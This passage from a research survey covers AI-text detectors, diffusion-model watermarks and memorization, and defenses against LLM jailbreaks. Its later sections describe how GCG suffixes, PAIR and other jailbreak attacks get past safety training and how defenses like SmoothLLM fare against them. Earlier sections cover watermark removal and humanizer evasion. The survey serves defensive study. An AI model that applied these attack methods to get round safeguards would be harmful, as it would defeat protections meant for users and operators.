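| Five experts, majority vote | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.3% | 0% |
| Pangram | 100% | 100% | 90.0% | 98.0% | 2.0% |
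| GPTZero | 100% | 100% | 46.7% | 85.3% | 0.7% |
| Binoculars | 100% | 60.0% | 6.7% | 66.7% | 1.3% |

The experts relied on words that chatbots overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial", and on formulaic structure and vaguely optimistic endings. They knew that people make more grammatical errors than models do, while the inexperienced readers assumed the reverse.

The result depends on combining the experts' votes. One expert caught none of the humanized articles, and another wrongly flagged 30 percent of the human articles in one round. A panel of five also costs $10 per article at the study's rates. The 150 human-written articles are too few to show that the panel's false positive rate is below about 2 percent, and because they were professionally edited, they don't show what the rate would be on student essays. A teacher who feels sure that an essay is AI-written may judge more like the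 study's confident nonexperts than like the panel.

### Commercial detectors in 2026

Commercial detectors have improved since RAID. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) ranks Pangram first among seven detectors, with an overall score of 0.982, and GPTZero second, with 0.909. Binoculars ranks lower. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Allaham and Diakopoulos found that Pangram and GPTZero made no errors on 200 human texts from RAID and 200 newly generated AI texts. The human texts may have been an easy test because RAID is public and the companies could have trained on them.

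The same researchers then tested both detectors on 105 articles from websites that journalists had identified as publishing AI text. Each detector labeled about 30 percent of the articles human, and the two disagreed on 19. Nobody knows who wrote the articles, so some of those labeled human may have been written by people.

In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), Binoculars and an open version of Pangram both caught between 72 and 73 percent of RAID's fully AI-written text. On text that people had co-written with a model, the Pangram version caught 94 percent and Binoculars 34 percent. Whether the higher detection rate is better depends on whether the writer was allowed to use AI.

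Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) studied that question at Notre Dame in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, using 642 abstracts of academic papers. Google's Gemini reworded each abstract and also wrote a new one from the paper itself. The team then ran the results through a *humanizer*, commercial software that rewrites text to evade detectors. The table gives the share of abstracts each detector flagged.

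| Abstracts | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Published 2013–15, unaltered | 0% | 0% |
| Published 2013–15, reworded by AI | 64.4% | 37.6% |
| New abstracts by AI, from 2013–15 articles | 97.4% | 84.3% |
| All AI versions from 2013–15, after humanizing | 1.5% | 4.0% |
| Published 2023–25, unaltered | 14.9% | 8.9% |

Neither detector flagged any of the 306 abstracts in the first row, which is an excellent result because those abstracts predate modern chatbots. The last row is harder to interpret because some of the recent authors may have used AI. Flags were much more common in theology, where Pangram flagged 27 percent of recent abstracts, than in chemistry, where it flagged 2 percent. Chemists may use AI less, but the detectors' scores also rose with the share of long and academic words.

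For the second row, the researchers told Gemini to improve the prose and make it sound more human, with at least some changes, which goes beyond correcting grammar. A detector that flagged the result had therefore correctly found AI wording, but the flag would still be a false accusation under a rule that permits such help. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026), which tested GPTZero, Pangram and Binoculars, raises the same problem for peer review.

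In 2025 Feizi's group reported an attack that reduced detection by an average of 88 percent across eight detectors, each set to a false positive rate of 1 percent (Cheng, Sadasivan and colleagues, *Adversarial Paraphrasing*).

### Why editing changes the result

Detectors analyze wording, which editing can change without changing the ideas. A chatbot that polishes a person's draft probably replaces some unusual words with likelier ones, which lowers the text's perplexity and makes it look more like AI writing. Replacing words in an AI text with less likely synonyms has the opposite effect. A classifier trained only on purely human and purely AI text has a related problem, because a polished draft belongs to neither group.

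A false positive rate also holds only for text similar to that used to set the threshold. Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, set nine detectors to flag 1 percent of untouched human documents, then altered the documents in ways a reader couldn't see. Binoculars flagged 62 percent of the altered documents from RAID, and two simpler detectors flagged every altered document in a second collection. Cleaning up the characters before scoring brought the rates back to normal, but it couldn't undo synonym swaps, which cut the share of AI texts Binoculars caught from 74 to 30 percent.

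Their study also shows how a test can hide this problem. Most researchers alter only the AI texts and compare them with unaltered human ones. In such a test, the invisible changes raised one simple detector's AUROC from 0.75 to nearly 1, which made AI text seem easier to detect. When the human texts were altered too, the AUROC was 0.58, because the detector had mostly been recognizing the alteration.

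### Accusing a student

The Notre Dame figures give a rough idea of what would happen in a school that allows students to polish their own work with AI. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 essays are entirely human, 300 are human but polished, and AI wrote the other 100. If essays behaved like the 2013–15 abstracts, the detectors would produce these results:

| Detector | AI-written essays flagged | Polished essays flagged | Share of flagged students who followed the rules |
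|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 97 | 193 | 67% |
| GPTZero | 84 | 113 | 57% |

Neither detector would flag any of the 600 untouched essays, so each maker could truthfully advertise a false positive rate of zero on human writing. If the 100 students who cheated also used a humanizer, GPTZero would catch about four of them and still flag the 113 students who had followed the rules.

A school can reduce the risk by acting only on the strongest label. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero and Pangram on essays submitted before ChatGPT existed. Both rarely labeled these essays "AI", but false alarms were much more common when "mixed" labels also counted. For GPTZero, counting both mixed and low-confidence results raised the false alarm rate about tenfold. Ignoring those results would protect more honest students but miss some essays partly written by AI.

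Even a correct flag doesn't show how much of the thinking was the student's. Karr and colleagues recommend that schools never treat a score as sufficient evidence of misconduct and examine drafts, revision histories and the student's explanation. Dugan and colleagues oppose any disciplinary use of detectors until the field widely adopts better standards for testing them.

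## Watermarks and memorization in image generators

Laws that require AI-generated content to be marked cover images as well as text. After developing a text watermark, Goldstein's group made one for image generators. Other Maryland researchers then tested how well such watermarks survive deliberate attacks. Goldstein's group also found that image generators sometimes reproduce pictures from their training data, and looked for ways to detect and prevent this.

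### How a diffusion model makes an image

Both lines of research concern *diffusion models*, the kind of generator behind Stable Diffusion, an openly available model. In training, software mixes a picture x₀ with random Gaussian noise ε:

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon$$

The number ᾱ falls from 1, where the picture is clean, to about 0, where only noise is left. A network learns to predict the noise from the mixture. To make a new picture, the software starts with pure noise, uses the network to estimate the noise, removes part of it, and repeats. Most of the experiments below use 50 of these steps. A text prompt steers each estimate. Stable Diffusion does this on a compressed version of the picture, and a decoder expands the result into pixels. With DDIM, a popular procedure, the only randomness is in the starting noise, so software can run the steps backward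 to estimate the noise that a finished picture came from.

### A pattern in the starting noise

*Tree-Ring Watermarks* (Wen, Kirchenbauer and colleagues, 2023) hides its mark in that starting noise. Earlier methods made small changes to a finished picture or trained the generator to add them. Tree-Ring uses the *Fourier transform*, which rewrites an array of numbers as a sum of waves. Slow waves, which describe broad shapes, are near the center of the transformed array, and fast waves, which describe fine detail, are farther out.

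The software replaces the values in a small circle at the center with a secret key made of concentric rings. Each ring has a single value, drawn at random from a bell curve. The software then reverses the transform and generates the picture as usual. The mark slightly changes the layout of the scene, but viewers can't distinguish the change from ordinary random variation.

To check a picture, the model's owner runs the generator backward, with an empty prompt because the original one is unknown, and computes

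$$\eta=\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{i\in M}|k_i-y_i|^2$$

Here k is the key, y is the Fourier transform of the recovered noise, M is the circle, and σ² is the average squared size of y's values inside it. A small η means the recovered noise is close to the key. For an unmarked picture, y should look like Gaussian noise, so the owner can calculate the chance of an η that small and set the threshold for any false positive rate.

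The watermark uses rings because rotating a picture rotates its Fourier transform by the same angle, which leaves a ring unchanged. A rotation of the finished picture is not guaranteed to carry back through the generator to the starting noise, but in the experiments it mostly did. The table gives AUROCs for Stable Diffusion, with 1,000 marked and 1,000 unmarked images in each run. RivaGAN uses a trained network to mark finished pictures, and DwtDct was the watermark that Stable Diffusion used at the time.

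| Watermark | Unaltered | Rotated | Cropped and rescaled | JPEG compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-Ring, ring key | 1.000 | 0.935 | 0.961 | 0.999 |
| Tree-Ring, random key without rings | 1.000 | 0.486 | 0.971 | 0.999 |
| Tree-Ring, circle of zeros | 0.999 | 0.994 | 0.999 | 0.984 |
| RivaGAN | 0.999 | 0.173 | 0.999 | 0.981 |
| DwtDct | 0.974 | 0.596 | 0.640 | 0.492 |

The circle of zeros survived rotation best, but it allows only one key and reduced image quality more than the others. The ring key barely affected quality. FID, a standard measure of how much a set of generated pictures differs from real ones, rose from 25.3 to 25.9, and the pictures matched their prompts as well as before.

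Detection rates were less impressive than AUROCs. At a false positive rate of 1 percent, the ring key detected an average of 69 percent of marked images across unaltered pictures and six kinds of alteration, compared with 45 percent for RivaGAN and 9 percent for DwtDct.

By design, only someone with the model can check for the mark, so outsiders depend on the owner. Wen and colleagues didn't know whether the method could give every user a separate key. According to *Hidden in the Noise* (2024), later research found that the method supports few distinguishable keys. The mark also shifts all of a model's pictures systematically. Attackers can estimate this shift from many examples and use it to remove or forge the mark.

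### A limit on subtle watermarks

Feizi's group had argued that paraphrasing defeats text watermarks, and it made a similar argument about images. Saberi, Sadasivan and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness of AI-Image Detectors*, studied an attack that adds random noise to a picture and then uses a diffusion model to clean it. If the watermark made only a small change, the noise covers the difference between marked and unmarked pictures, and cleaning can't bring it back. They proved that after the attack, for any detector,

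$$\text{missed share}+\text{FPR}\;\ge\;1-\operatorname{erf}\!\left(\frac{W}{2\sqrt2}\sqrt{\frac{\bar\alpha}{1-\bar\alpha}}\right)$$

The missed share is the fraction of marked pictures that the detector no longer flags, and FPR is the false positive rate. W is the Wasserstein distance between marked and unmarked pictures, roughly the average change needed to turn one collection into the other. The function erf rises from 0 to 1 as its input grows, so subtler marks and heavier noise both raise the limit on the right.

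If ᾱ is 0.5 and W is 2, the two error rates must add up to at least 32 percent, so a detector with 1 percent false positives misses at least 31 percent of marked pictures. But RivaGAN's mark, the subtlest the team measured, changed pictures by an average of 4.19. If W is 4.19, the minimum sum is only about 4 percent. The true W may be smaller, because the measured average is an upper bound on it.

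Detection in the experiments was much worse than this limit requires. In a test with 100 marked pictures per watermark, the attack reduced the AUROC of five subtle watermarks to between 0.54 and 0.64. A better detector might therefore recover some of these marks.

Tree-Ring changed pictures by an average of 118, because it alters their whole layout, and its AUROC stayed at 0.98 under the same attack. The team attacked such marks by training a substitute classifier to recognize watermarked pictures and making adversarial examples against it. With changes of at most 2/255 per pixel value, Tree-Ring's AUROC dropped to 0.14. It fell below 0.5 because the attack also made unmarked pictures look marked. Cleaning the pictures before checking them raised the AUROC from 0.035 to 0.89 at a limit of 4/255, but only to 0.07 at 12/255.

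StegaStamp, a watermark designed to survive printing and photographing, withstood larger changes. The attack reduced its detector to guessing only when allowed changes of up to 12/255, which may be visible. Saberi and colleagues also tried spoofing, as Feizi's group had with text. They watermarked images of random noise and blended them into real photographs, which made detectors flag the photographs as watermarked.

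They extended the theory to detectors that look for AI-made images without a watermark. If a detector's output must stay the same when noise disturbs its internal representation of a picture, its AUROC has an upper limit of nearly the same form as the one Feizi's group proved for text. The more noise the detector must tolerate, the lower the limit. In tests on real and faked faces, more robust detectors scored lower, as the theory predicted.

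### WAVES and the removal contest

Researchers had tested image watermarks with different attacks, error rates and measures of quality, which made the results hard to compare. In *WAVES*, An, Ding and colleagues (2024) ran 26 attacks on three watermarks under the same conditions. The team included Furong Huang, as well as Goldstein and Wen, who had helped design Tree-Ring, one of the three watermarks. The survey *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025) calls WAVES the first comprehensive benchmark of its kind.

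The table gives the share of watermarked pictures detected at a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, averaged over several strengths of each attack. Stable Signature adds its watermark through the generator's decoder, while StegaStamp adds one to the finished picture.

| Attack | Tree-Ring | Stable Signature | StegaStamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 37.5% | 59.4% | 35.7% |
| Cropping and rescaling | 33.2% | 99.5% | 54.0% |
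| JPEG compression | 92.9% | 79.3% | 99.8% |
| Remaking the picture with a diffusion model | 61.2% | 0.1% | 94.3% |
| Adversarial change using the generator's own encoder | 44.8% | 99.8% | 100.0% |

Tree-Ring looks much weaker in WAVES than in its designers' tests. WAVES uses a false positive rate ten times stricter, takes its unmarked pictures from real photographs rather than the same generator, and includes severe alterations in its averages. The two sets of figures don't contradict each other, but the WAVES figures are more useful to a platform that checks millions of photographs.

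Each watermark's weaknesses follow from where the mark is placed. Tree-Ring's detector first compresses the picture with the generator's encoder, so a small change that disturbs the compressed version hides the mark. Stable Signature loses its mark when a different decoder remakes the picture. An and colleagues therefore advise companies not to build generators around publicly available encoders and decoders. OpenAI had done so with DALL·E 3. StegaStamp was the most robust overall, probably because its designers trained it on simulated real-world damage, but it can leave visible traces.

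Saberi and colleagues wrote that their attack on Tree-Ring worked equally well whether they trained the substitute classifier on ordinary photographs or on unmarked generated pictures. In WAVES, however, a similar attack failed completely with ordinary photographs. The difference matters because an attacker can't get unmarked pictures from a company that marks all its output. But WAVES also included an attack that needed only marked pictures from two users, and it cut Tree-Ring's detection rate to 49 percent.

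Erasing the Invisible, a contest at the 2024 NeurIPS machine learning conference, then invited outsiders to remove watermarks without spoiling the pictures. It had 65 participants, according to *Watermark Overwriting Attack on StegaStamp algorithm* (2025). *First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge* (Shamshad, Bakr and colleagues, 2025) describes two tracks of 300 marked pictures each. In one track, contestants knew the watermarking methods but not their settings. In the other, they knew nothing about the watermarks. The organizers counted the pictures that a detector still flagged at a false positive rate of 0.1 percent and scored image quality with eight measures.

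Shamshad's team won both tracks. Watermarks were still detectable in only 3.7 percent of its pictures when it knew the watermarking methods and 4.3 percent when it didn't, so keeping the methods secret gave little protection. Half the pictures in the known-methods track carried a version of StegaStamp. Even if all 11 pictures still flagged had carried it, StegaStamp's detection rate would have been only about 7 percent, far below its WAVES results. Contestants could check their scores up to five times a day, which an attacker facing a private detector couldn't do.

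### What counts as a copy

Watermarks help trace pictures to the generator that made them, but a generated picture may be a copy of someone else's work. In *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?* (2022), Somepalli, Singla and colleagues counted a generated picture as a copy if an object in its foreground or background also appears in a training picture, ignoring minor differences such as a change of color. They excluded similarities of style because these are subjective and usually don't infringe copyright.

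To find copies automatically, the researchers compared ten image-matching methods on ten datasets. For most later measurements they used SSCD, a network trained for copy detection, which scores how similar two images are. They treated a score above 0.5 as a likely copy.

Models trained on 300 or 3,000 celebrity photographs blatantly copied some of them, while a model trained on the full set of 30,000 made similar but not identical faces. A larger model trained on ImageNet showed no significant copying in 100,000 generated pictures. Stable Diffusion did copy, despite being trained on over two billion images. The group measured the rate of copying again in *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models* (Somepalli, Singla and colleagues, 2023).

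| | 2022 study | 2023 study |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion version | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| Prompts | 9,000 captions from the training data | 100,000 prompts from real users |
| Training pictures searched | 12 million | About 400 million |
| Outputs with similarity above 0.5 | 1.88% | 1.2% |

Both studies probably missed copies, since neither searched all the training data. The 2022 search covered less than 0.6 percent of it. But training captions may trigger more copying than ordinary prompts, and plain textures caused some false matches in 2023. The lower rate in 2023 therefore doesn't show that version 2.1 copied less.

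### Duplicated pictures and captions

Repeated training pictures may explain some of the copying, but probably not all of it. In the 2022 study, pictures that Stable Diffusion had closely copied appeared in the searched data 34.1 times on average, compared with 11.6 times for a random picture. But the models trained on small sets copied pictures that probably had no duplicates. Certain phrases also triggered copying. Adding a phrase from advertisements for printed canvases to a prompt produced the same sofa about 20 percent of the time.

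The 2023 study found that captions also affect whether a model copies its training pictures. The researchers identified about 50 pictures with at least 250 near-identical copies each in part of the training data. Version 1.4 reproduced some of them, but only when the captions of the copies were also similar. Version 2.1, whose developers had removed duplicates before training, reproduced almost none of these 50 but still copied other pictures.

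The team then fine-tuned version 2.1 on small sets of pictures and varied the captions. It copied least when every picture had the same caption and most when each had its own description. Unique captions made of random words led to less copying than accurate descriptions did. Somepalli and colleagues compare a specific caption to a key that retrieves one picture from the model's memory. Repeating a picture with its caption increased copying, but giving each repetition a different caption reduced it, even as the number of repetitions grew.

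Varying the captions worsened FID moderately at higher levels of duplication. The loss in quality is hard to judge, because FID improves when pictures resemble the training set, and a model that memorized the set perfectly would score very well. In the caption experiment, the model that copied most had an FID of 17.7, and the one that copied least had 40.6. That difference may partly reflect lower quality and partly fewer copies.

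### Detecting memorization from the prompt's influence

Searching hundreds of millions of pictures after every request is impractical. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting, Explaining, and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models*, found a signal inside the generator instead. At each step, Stable Diffusion estimates the noise twice, once with the prompt p and once with an empty prompt ∅, and combines the results:

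$$\hat\varepsilon=\varepsilon(x_t,\varnothing)+s\,\big[\varepsilon(x_t,p)-\varepsilon(x_t,\varnothing)\big]$$

The number s sets how closely the picture follows the prompt. The term in square brackets is the text-conditioned prediction, the change that the prompt makes to the estimate. Different starting noise normally leads to different pictures, but a memorized prompt leads to the same picture whatever the noise, so it must change the estimate by an unusually large amount. The detector measures the size of the bracketed term, averages it over the steps, and flags prompts with a high average.

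The team tested 500 prompts known to produce copies and 2,000 others that it assumed did not. The older method in the table generates many pictures for each prompt and checks whether they are nearly identical.

| Method | AUROC | Detected at 1% false positives | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| New method, one picture, first step only | 0.960 | 76.0% | 0.2 |
| New method, one picture, first 10 steps | 0.989 | 94.4% | 1.9 |
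| Older method, 16 finished pictures | 0.934 | 52.3% | 39.6 |

A service could therefore stop a copy before finishing the picture. But copies are rare, so false alarms would be common. If 1.2 percent of 100,000 prompts led to copies, the first-step version would flag 912 of those 1,200 prompts and 988 of the other 98,800. Pictures that repeat only part of a training image also give a weaker signal than exact copies, and *Exploring Local Memorization in Diffusion Models via Bright Ending Attention* (2024) treats them as a separate problem.

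### Reducing copying

The same measurement can help identify the words that cause the copying. Software adjusts the numerical version of the prompt to shrink the text-conditioned prediction, and the words whose numbers change most are the likely triggers. Some are symbols or trivial words that a person would overlook. The service can ask the user to rephrase them, or generate the picture from the adjusted prompt, which adds at most six seconds. A false alarm therefore does little harm if the service adjusts flagged prompts instead of refusing them.

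Developers can also reduce copying during training by skipping any picture whose text-conditioned prediction is too large. This lengthened a nine-hour training run to about ten hours. Both methods are adjustable, and stronger settings reduce copying more but make pictures follow their prompts less closely. Wen and colleagues found this tradeoff milder than with the best earlier method from Goldstein's group, which inserts random words into the prompt. *Mitigate Replication and Copying in Diffusion Models* (2023) reduces copying by using vaguer training captions, only five words long.

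Commercial services have used cruder measures. Midjourney, an image-generation company, banned prompts containing "Afghan" to prevent copies of a famous photograph of an Afghan girl, but Wen and colleagues note that other prompts can still produce them. The 2023 copying study mentions then-pending lawsuits over whether companies are liable when their generators reproduce existing images.

Researchers are still developing detectors, including one in *Detecting and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models through Anisotropy of the Log-Probability* (2026). *Broken Memories* (2026) uses the 2024 Maryland measure as a baseline. Its detection tests use Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5 and 2.1, so they don't show how often the latest commercial generators copy.

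## SmoothLLM and other early defenses against jailbreaks

In October 2023, Alexander Robey, Eric Wong, Hamed Hassani and George Pappas at Penn released SmoothLLM, a defense that needs only a few extra runs of the chatbot and a way to judge the responses. Unlike erase-and-check, the certified jailbreak defense that Soheil Feizi co-developed, it doesn't need a separate safety filter. SmoothLLM uses the voting idea from randomized smoothing, but its guarantee depends on an assumption about the attacks. In September 2023, Tom Goldstein's group at Maryland had tested several simpler defenses, one of which stops the GCG attack about as well as SmoothLLM does.

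### Suffixes that break easily

The string that GCG appends to a harmful request, called a suffix, usually looks like gibberish. Robey and colleagues generated suffixes against two open models for the requests in AdvBench, then changed some of the characters at random. The original suffixes succeeded 98 percent of the time against Vicuna and 51 percent against Llama-2. Changing about 10 percent of a suffix's characters brought the success rate below 1 percent for some types of change. (The paper's text gives this result for insertions and patches, while a figure caption gives it for swaps.)

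A model can often understand a request with a few wrong letters, so random typos throughout a prompt should damage the attack more than the request. The chatbot can then recognize the request and refuse it.

### Voting on altered copies

SmoothLLM handles each prompt in five steps:

1. It makes N copies of the whole prompt.
2. It randomly alters q percent of the characters in each copy.
3. It sends every copy to the chatbot and collects the responses.
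4. A judge labels each response as a jailbreak or not.
5. If more than half the responses are jailbreaks, it returns one of them at random. Otherwise it returns one of the other responses at random.

The alterations can insert new characters, swap existing characters for random ones, or patch the prompt by replacing a run of adjacent characters. The software doesn't have to locate the suffix or detect whether there is one. Unlike an image classifier, a chatbot rarely gives the same output twice, so the vote counts the judge's labels instead of the responses.

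Robey and his co-authors also set four requirements for any jailbreak defense:

- **Attack mitigation:** it should stop attacks both in tests and provably, including adaptive attacks.
- **Non-conservatism:** it should still give useful answers to ordinary prompts.
- **Efficiency:** it should avoid retraining the model and use few extra queries.
- **Compatibility:** it should work with any model, including those that outsiders can only query.

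SmoothLLM is compatible by design because it uses only the model's responses. The other three requirements are harder to meet.

### A guarantee that depends on the attack

The mathematical analysis assumes that a suffix S is *k-unstable*, meaning that the jailbreak fails exactly when at least k of the suffix's characters have changed:

$$\text{JB}\big(\text{LLM}([G;S'])\big)=0\iff d_H(S,S')\ge k$$

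Here G is the request, S′ is the altered suffix, and d_H counts the positions where the two suffixes differ. JB is the judge, which outputs 1 for a jailbreak and 0 otherwise.

Let α be the probability that one altered copy gets a safe response. The software alters each copy independently, so the probability that the defense succeeds is

$$\text{DSP}=\sum_{s\,\ge\,N/2}\frac{N!}{s!\,(N-s)!}\;\alpha^{s}\,(1-\alpha)^{N-s}$$

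where s is the number of safe responses among the N copies.

If α is 0.7, eleven copies give about a 92 percent chance of a safe response. Because the software treats a tie as safe, ten copies do slightly better, at 95 percent, and two copies already give 91 percent. But voting helps only if α is high enough. If α is 0.4, using eleven copies instead of one lowers the chance of a safe response from 40 to 25 percent.

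The assumption about k makes it possible to calculate α. Suppose the prompt has m characters, of which m_S are in the suffix, and the software swaps M characters for random ones from an alphabet of 100. Then

$$\alpha=\sum_{i=k}^{\min(M,m_S)}\frac{\binom{m_S}{i}\binom{m-m_S}{M-i}}{\binom{m}{M}}\;\sum_{\ell=k}^{i}\binom{i}{\ell}(0.99)^{\ell}(0.01)^{i-\ell}$$

The fraction is the chance that exactly i swaps land in the suffix. A swap can leave a character unchanged, because the random draw picks the original character 1 percent of the time, so the inner sum gives the chance that at least k of those i swaps change a character. The June 2024 version of the paper has M in place of m_S in the first binomial, apparently by mistake. For a three-character prompt with a two-character suffix, that version gives a single swap a one-third chance of landing in the suffix, but the true chance is two-thirds.

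The next table applies the corrected formula to prompts of 168 characters with 96 in the suffix, the averages for the Llama-2 attacks.

| Changes needed to break the attack (k) | Characters swapped (q) | One copy is safe | Vote of ten copies is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 5 | 5% | 51% | 66% |
| 8 | 5% | 1% | Almost 0% |
| 8 | 10% | 79% | 99% |

The guarantee is therefore very sensitive to k, which depends on the attack and the model. A defender facing a new attack doesn't know k, and an attacker can look for a suffix with a higher k. Even for GCG, the assumption is simplified, because some characters in a suffix probably matter more than others. An attack in fluent language may not have a small k, since a few typos leave its meaning intact. Robey and colleagues call their result a certificate, but it covers only attacks already known to be fragile, unlike the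 certificate for erase-and-check.

### Attack success with and without the defense

SmoothLLM reduced GCG's success rate to below 1 percent on both open models when it used swaps and more than six copies. It also reduced the rate to below 1 percent when suffixes made for the open models were reused against closed ones. Without a defense, suffixes made for Vicuna succeeded 28.7 percent of the time against GPT-3.5, 24.9 percent against Google's PaLM-2 and 5.6 percent against GPT-4. Robey and colleagues also report that two other suffix attacks, RandomSearch and AmpleGCG, had near-zero success against SmoothLLM.

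Many of these headline results use whichever of 30 combinations of N and q worked best, so they are probably optimistic. The table below gives attack success rates on a standard set of harmful requests. It is a fairer test because it uses ten copies and a q of 5 percent throughout. PAIR's prompts are in ordinary English, and a perplexity filter blocks prompts to which a language model assigns a very low probability.

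| Attack | Defense | Vicuna | Llama-2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | None | 58% | 2% | 34% | 1% |
| GCG | Perplexity filter | 1% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| GCG | SmoothLLM | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| PAIR | None | 82% | 4% | 76% | 50% |
| PAIR | Perplexity filter | 81% | 4% | 15% | 43% |
| PAIR | SmoothLLM | 47% | 1% | 12% | 25% |

SmoothLLM reduced GCG's success to nearly zero but only roughly halved PAIR's success on Vicuna and GPT-4. On GPT-3.5, it reduced PAIR's success about sixfold, compared with the 29-fold reduction the team reports elsewhere.

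Using two copies of a prompt, which adds only one query, and swapping 10 percent of the characters cut GCG's success from 98 to 13.9 percent on Vicuna and from 52 to 3.1 percent on Llama-2. The Vicuna figure is hard to reconcile with the fragility test. If one altered suffix works less than 1 percent of the time, a jailbreak that needs two altered copies to succeed should be rarer still. Part of the difference may come from the judge used in the GCG tests, which counted any response without a stock refusal phrase as a jailbreak. Robey and colleagues found that heavily altered prompts often led the model to reply that the question made no sense, and the judge counted those replies as jailbreaks.

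Independent tests were less favorable. Hase and colleagues ran SmoothLLM on Vicuna with ten copies of each prompt and 10 percent of the characters swapped. GCG's success rate fell from 94 to 7 percent, but PAIR's fell only from 84 to 66 percent. For RandomSearch, they cite JailbreakBench's success rates of 0 percent on Llama-2 and 68 percent on Vicuna, the latter well above the near-zero rate that the Penn team reported. RandomSearch combines its suffix with a hand-written template, which may withstand character swaps better than the suffix does.

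### The cost to ordinary users

The GCG attack uses about 256,000 queries and 90 minutes on a fast processor to make one suffix. For each prompt, SmoothLLM typically uses at most 20 queries and took about four seconds. The Penn team concluded that the attacker bears most of the computational burden. But attackers can reuse a suffix, while a provider has to run every copy of every prompt, including harmless ones.

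The loss of quality is a bigger problem. Ordinary users get answers to damaged versions of their questions. On PIQA, a test of common sense about physical objects, patches covering 5 percent of the prompt lowered Llama-2's accuracy from 76.7 to 70.3 percent and Vicuna's from 77.4 to 71.9 percent, even with 20 copies. On OpenBookQA, a science test, Llama-2 fell from 33.8 to 25.6 percent and Vicuna from 33.1 to 25.8 percent. OpenBookQA questions have four options, so the defended models did hardly better than guessing, although Robey and colleagues describe the defended and undefended results on this test as particularly close.

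The damage is also severe when a prompt contains exact instructions, such as a word limit. In tests by Hase and colleagues, Vicuna followed the instructions in 47 percent of prompts without SmoothLLM and 24 percent with it. Vicuna's score on AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with reference answers, fell from 61.5 to 27.8 percent.

The Penn team tried to fix this by answering the original prompt whenever the vote found no jailbreak, and by changing the threshold so that a single safe response was enough to decide the vote. This variant followed instructions as well as an undefended model, and attack success rates stayed about the same. However, the rule can't work as described, because when the altered copies of an attack all produce refusals, the vote finds no jailbreak and the software would then run the original attack. Since the measured success rates stayed low, the team probably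 ran something different from what they described.

### Maryland's baseline defenses

Neel Jain, John Kirchenbauer, Goldstein and colleagues published *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* in September 2023. They considered several defenses that already existed in some form:

- A *perplexity filter* rejects prompts whose perplexity is above a threshold.
- *Paraphrasing* has a second language model reword the prompt before the chatbot receives it.
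- *Retokenization* splits words into different tokens, so the chatbot receives the same text as a different sequence.
- *Adversarial training* trains the model on attacks.

According to Robey and colleagues, detection performed strongly in the Maryland results, but adversarial training required too much computation. In the Penn timings, each GCG suffix took 90 minutes to generate, so even 1,000 attacks would take 1,500 processor hours, and they would go out of date as training changed the model. Image classifiers can be trained this way because each attack takes only a few passes through the network.

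The perplexity filter works well against GCG because the gibberish GCG produces is very improbable text. In the table above, it did as well as SmoothLLM against GCG, without needing altered copies or votes. Hase and colleagues found that a filter could catch every GCG attack while rejecting less than 1 percent of ordinary prompts. Against PAIR and RandomSearch it was almost useless, since any threshold low enough to catch most attacks rejected a similar or larger share of ordinary prompts. SmoothLLM's main advantage over the filter is therefore its partial protection against fluent attacks.

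Paraphrasing works against more kinds of attack but changes ordinary prompts too. Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*, tested it on Vicuna with attacks that had all succeeded against the undefended model. Paraphrasing reduced the success rate to 20 percent for GCG and 36 percent for PAIR, but the share of instructions that Vicuna followed also fell, from 46.8 to 29.8 percent.

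### Rewriting the copies instead of damaging them

Ji's team, which included Robey and his three SmoothLLM co-authors, combined paraphrasing with voting. Their method, SemanticSmooth, makes several copies of a prompt and has the chatbot rewrite each one in a way that should preserve its meaning. The chatbot can correct the spelling, put verbs in the past tense, substitute synonyms, translate, summarize, paraphrase or reformat the text. A judge then labels the responses and the software takes a vote, as in SmoothLLM.

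The best way to rewrite a prompt depends on the prompt. Correcting the spelling changes much of a GCG suffix but leaves a well-written PAIR prompt almost unchanged. A summary may remove the fictional story that PAIR adds to a request, but it can also lose details that an ordinary user needs. The team therefore trained a small network to select the type of rewriting for each prompt. It selected summarizing and reformatting more often for attacks, and spelling correction and tense changes more often for harmless prompts.

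With these choices, Vicuna followed 44.2 percent of instructions, close to its undefended 46.8 percent and far above the 18.7 percent under SmoothLLM with swaps. PAIR's success fell to 20 percent, compared with 46 percent under SmoothLLM. Choosing the rewriting at random lowered instruction following to 30.7 percent and raised PAIR's success to 44 percent, so most of the improvement came from the trained network. The network's training set included GCG attacks, PAIR attacks and different examples from the same instruction test, so it might choose less well for unfamiliar prompts. It still reduced the success of AutoDAN, an attack that wasn't in the training set, to 26 percent.

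When Vicuna paraphrased GCG attacks, it often turned the gibberish into a readable instruction. Ji and colleagues showed people a response and two paraphrased attacks, and asked which attack had produced the response. Participants chose correctly 74 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Of 100 paraphrased attacks, 83 used tactics familiar from human-written jailbreaks, such as role play or asking for an unusual format. GCG suffixes may therefore carry some meaning for the model, but in a form that typos easily destroy.

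### Replacing the assumption about k

The 2026 method by Lin and colleagues combines SmoothLLM's typos with SemanticSmooth's rewriting by damaging each copy of the prompt and then repairing it. On the newer Qwen2.5 model, GCG succeeded 10.3 percent of the time when the method only damaged the copies, and 1 percent when it also repaired them. Lin and colleagues argue that the two steps don't cancel out because the damage affects a few words while the repair rewrites the whole prompt. The method took 7.7 seconds with ten copies, compared with 0.7 seconds without a defense.

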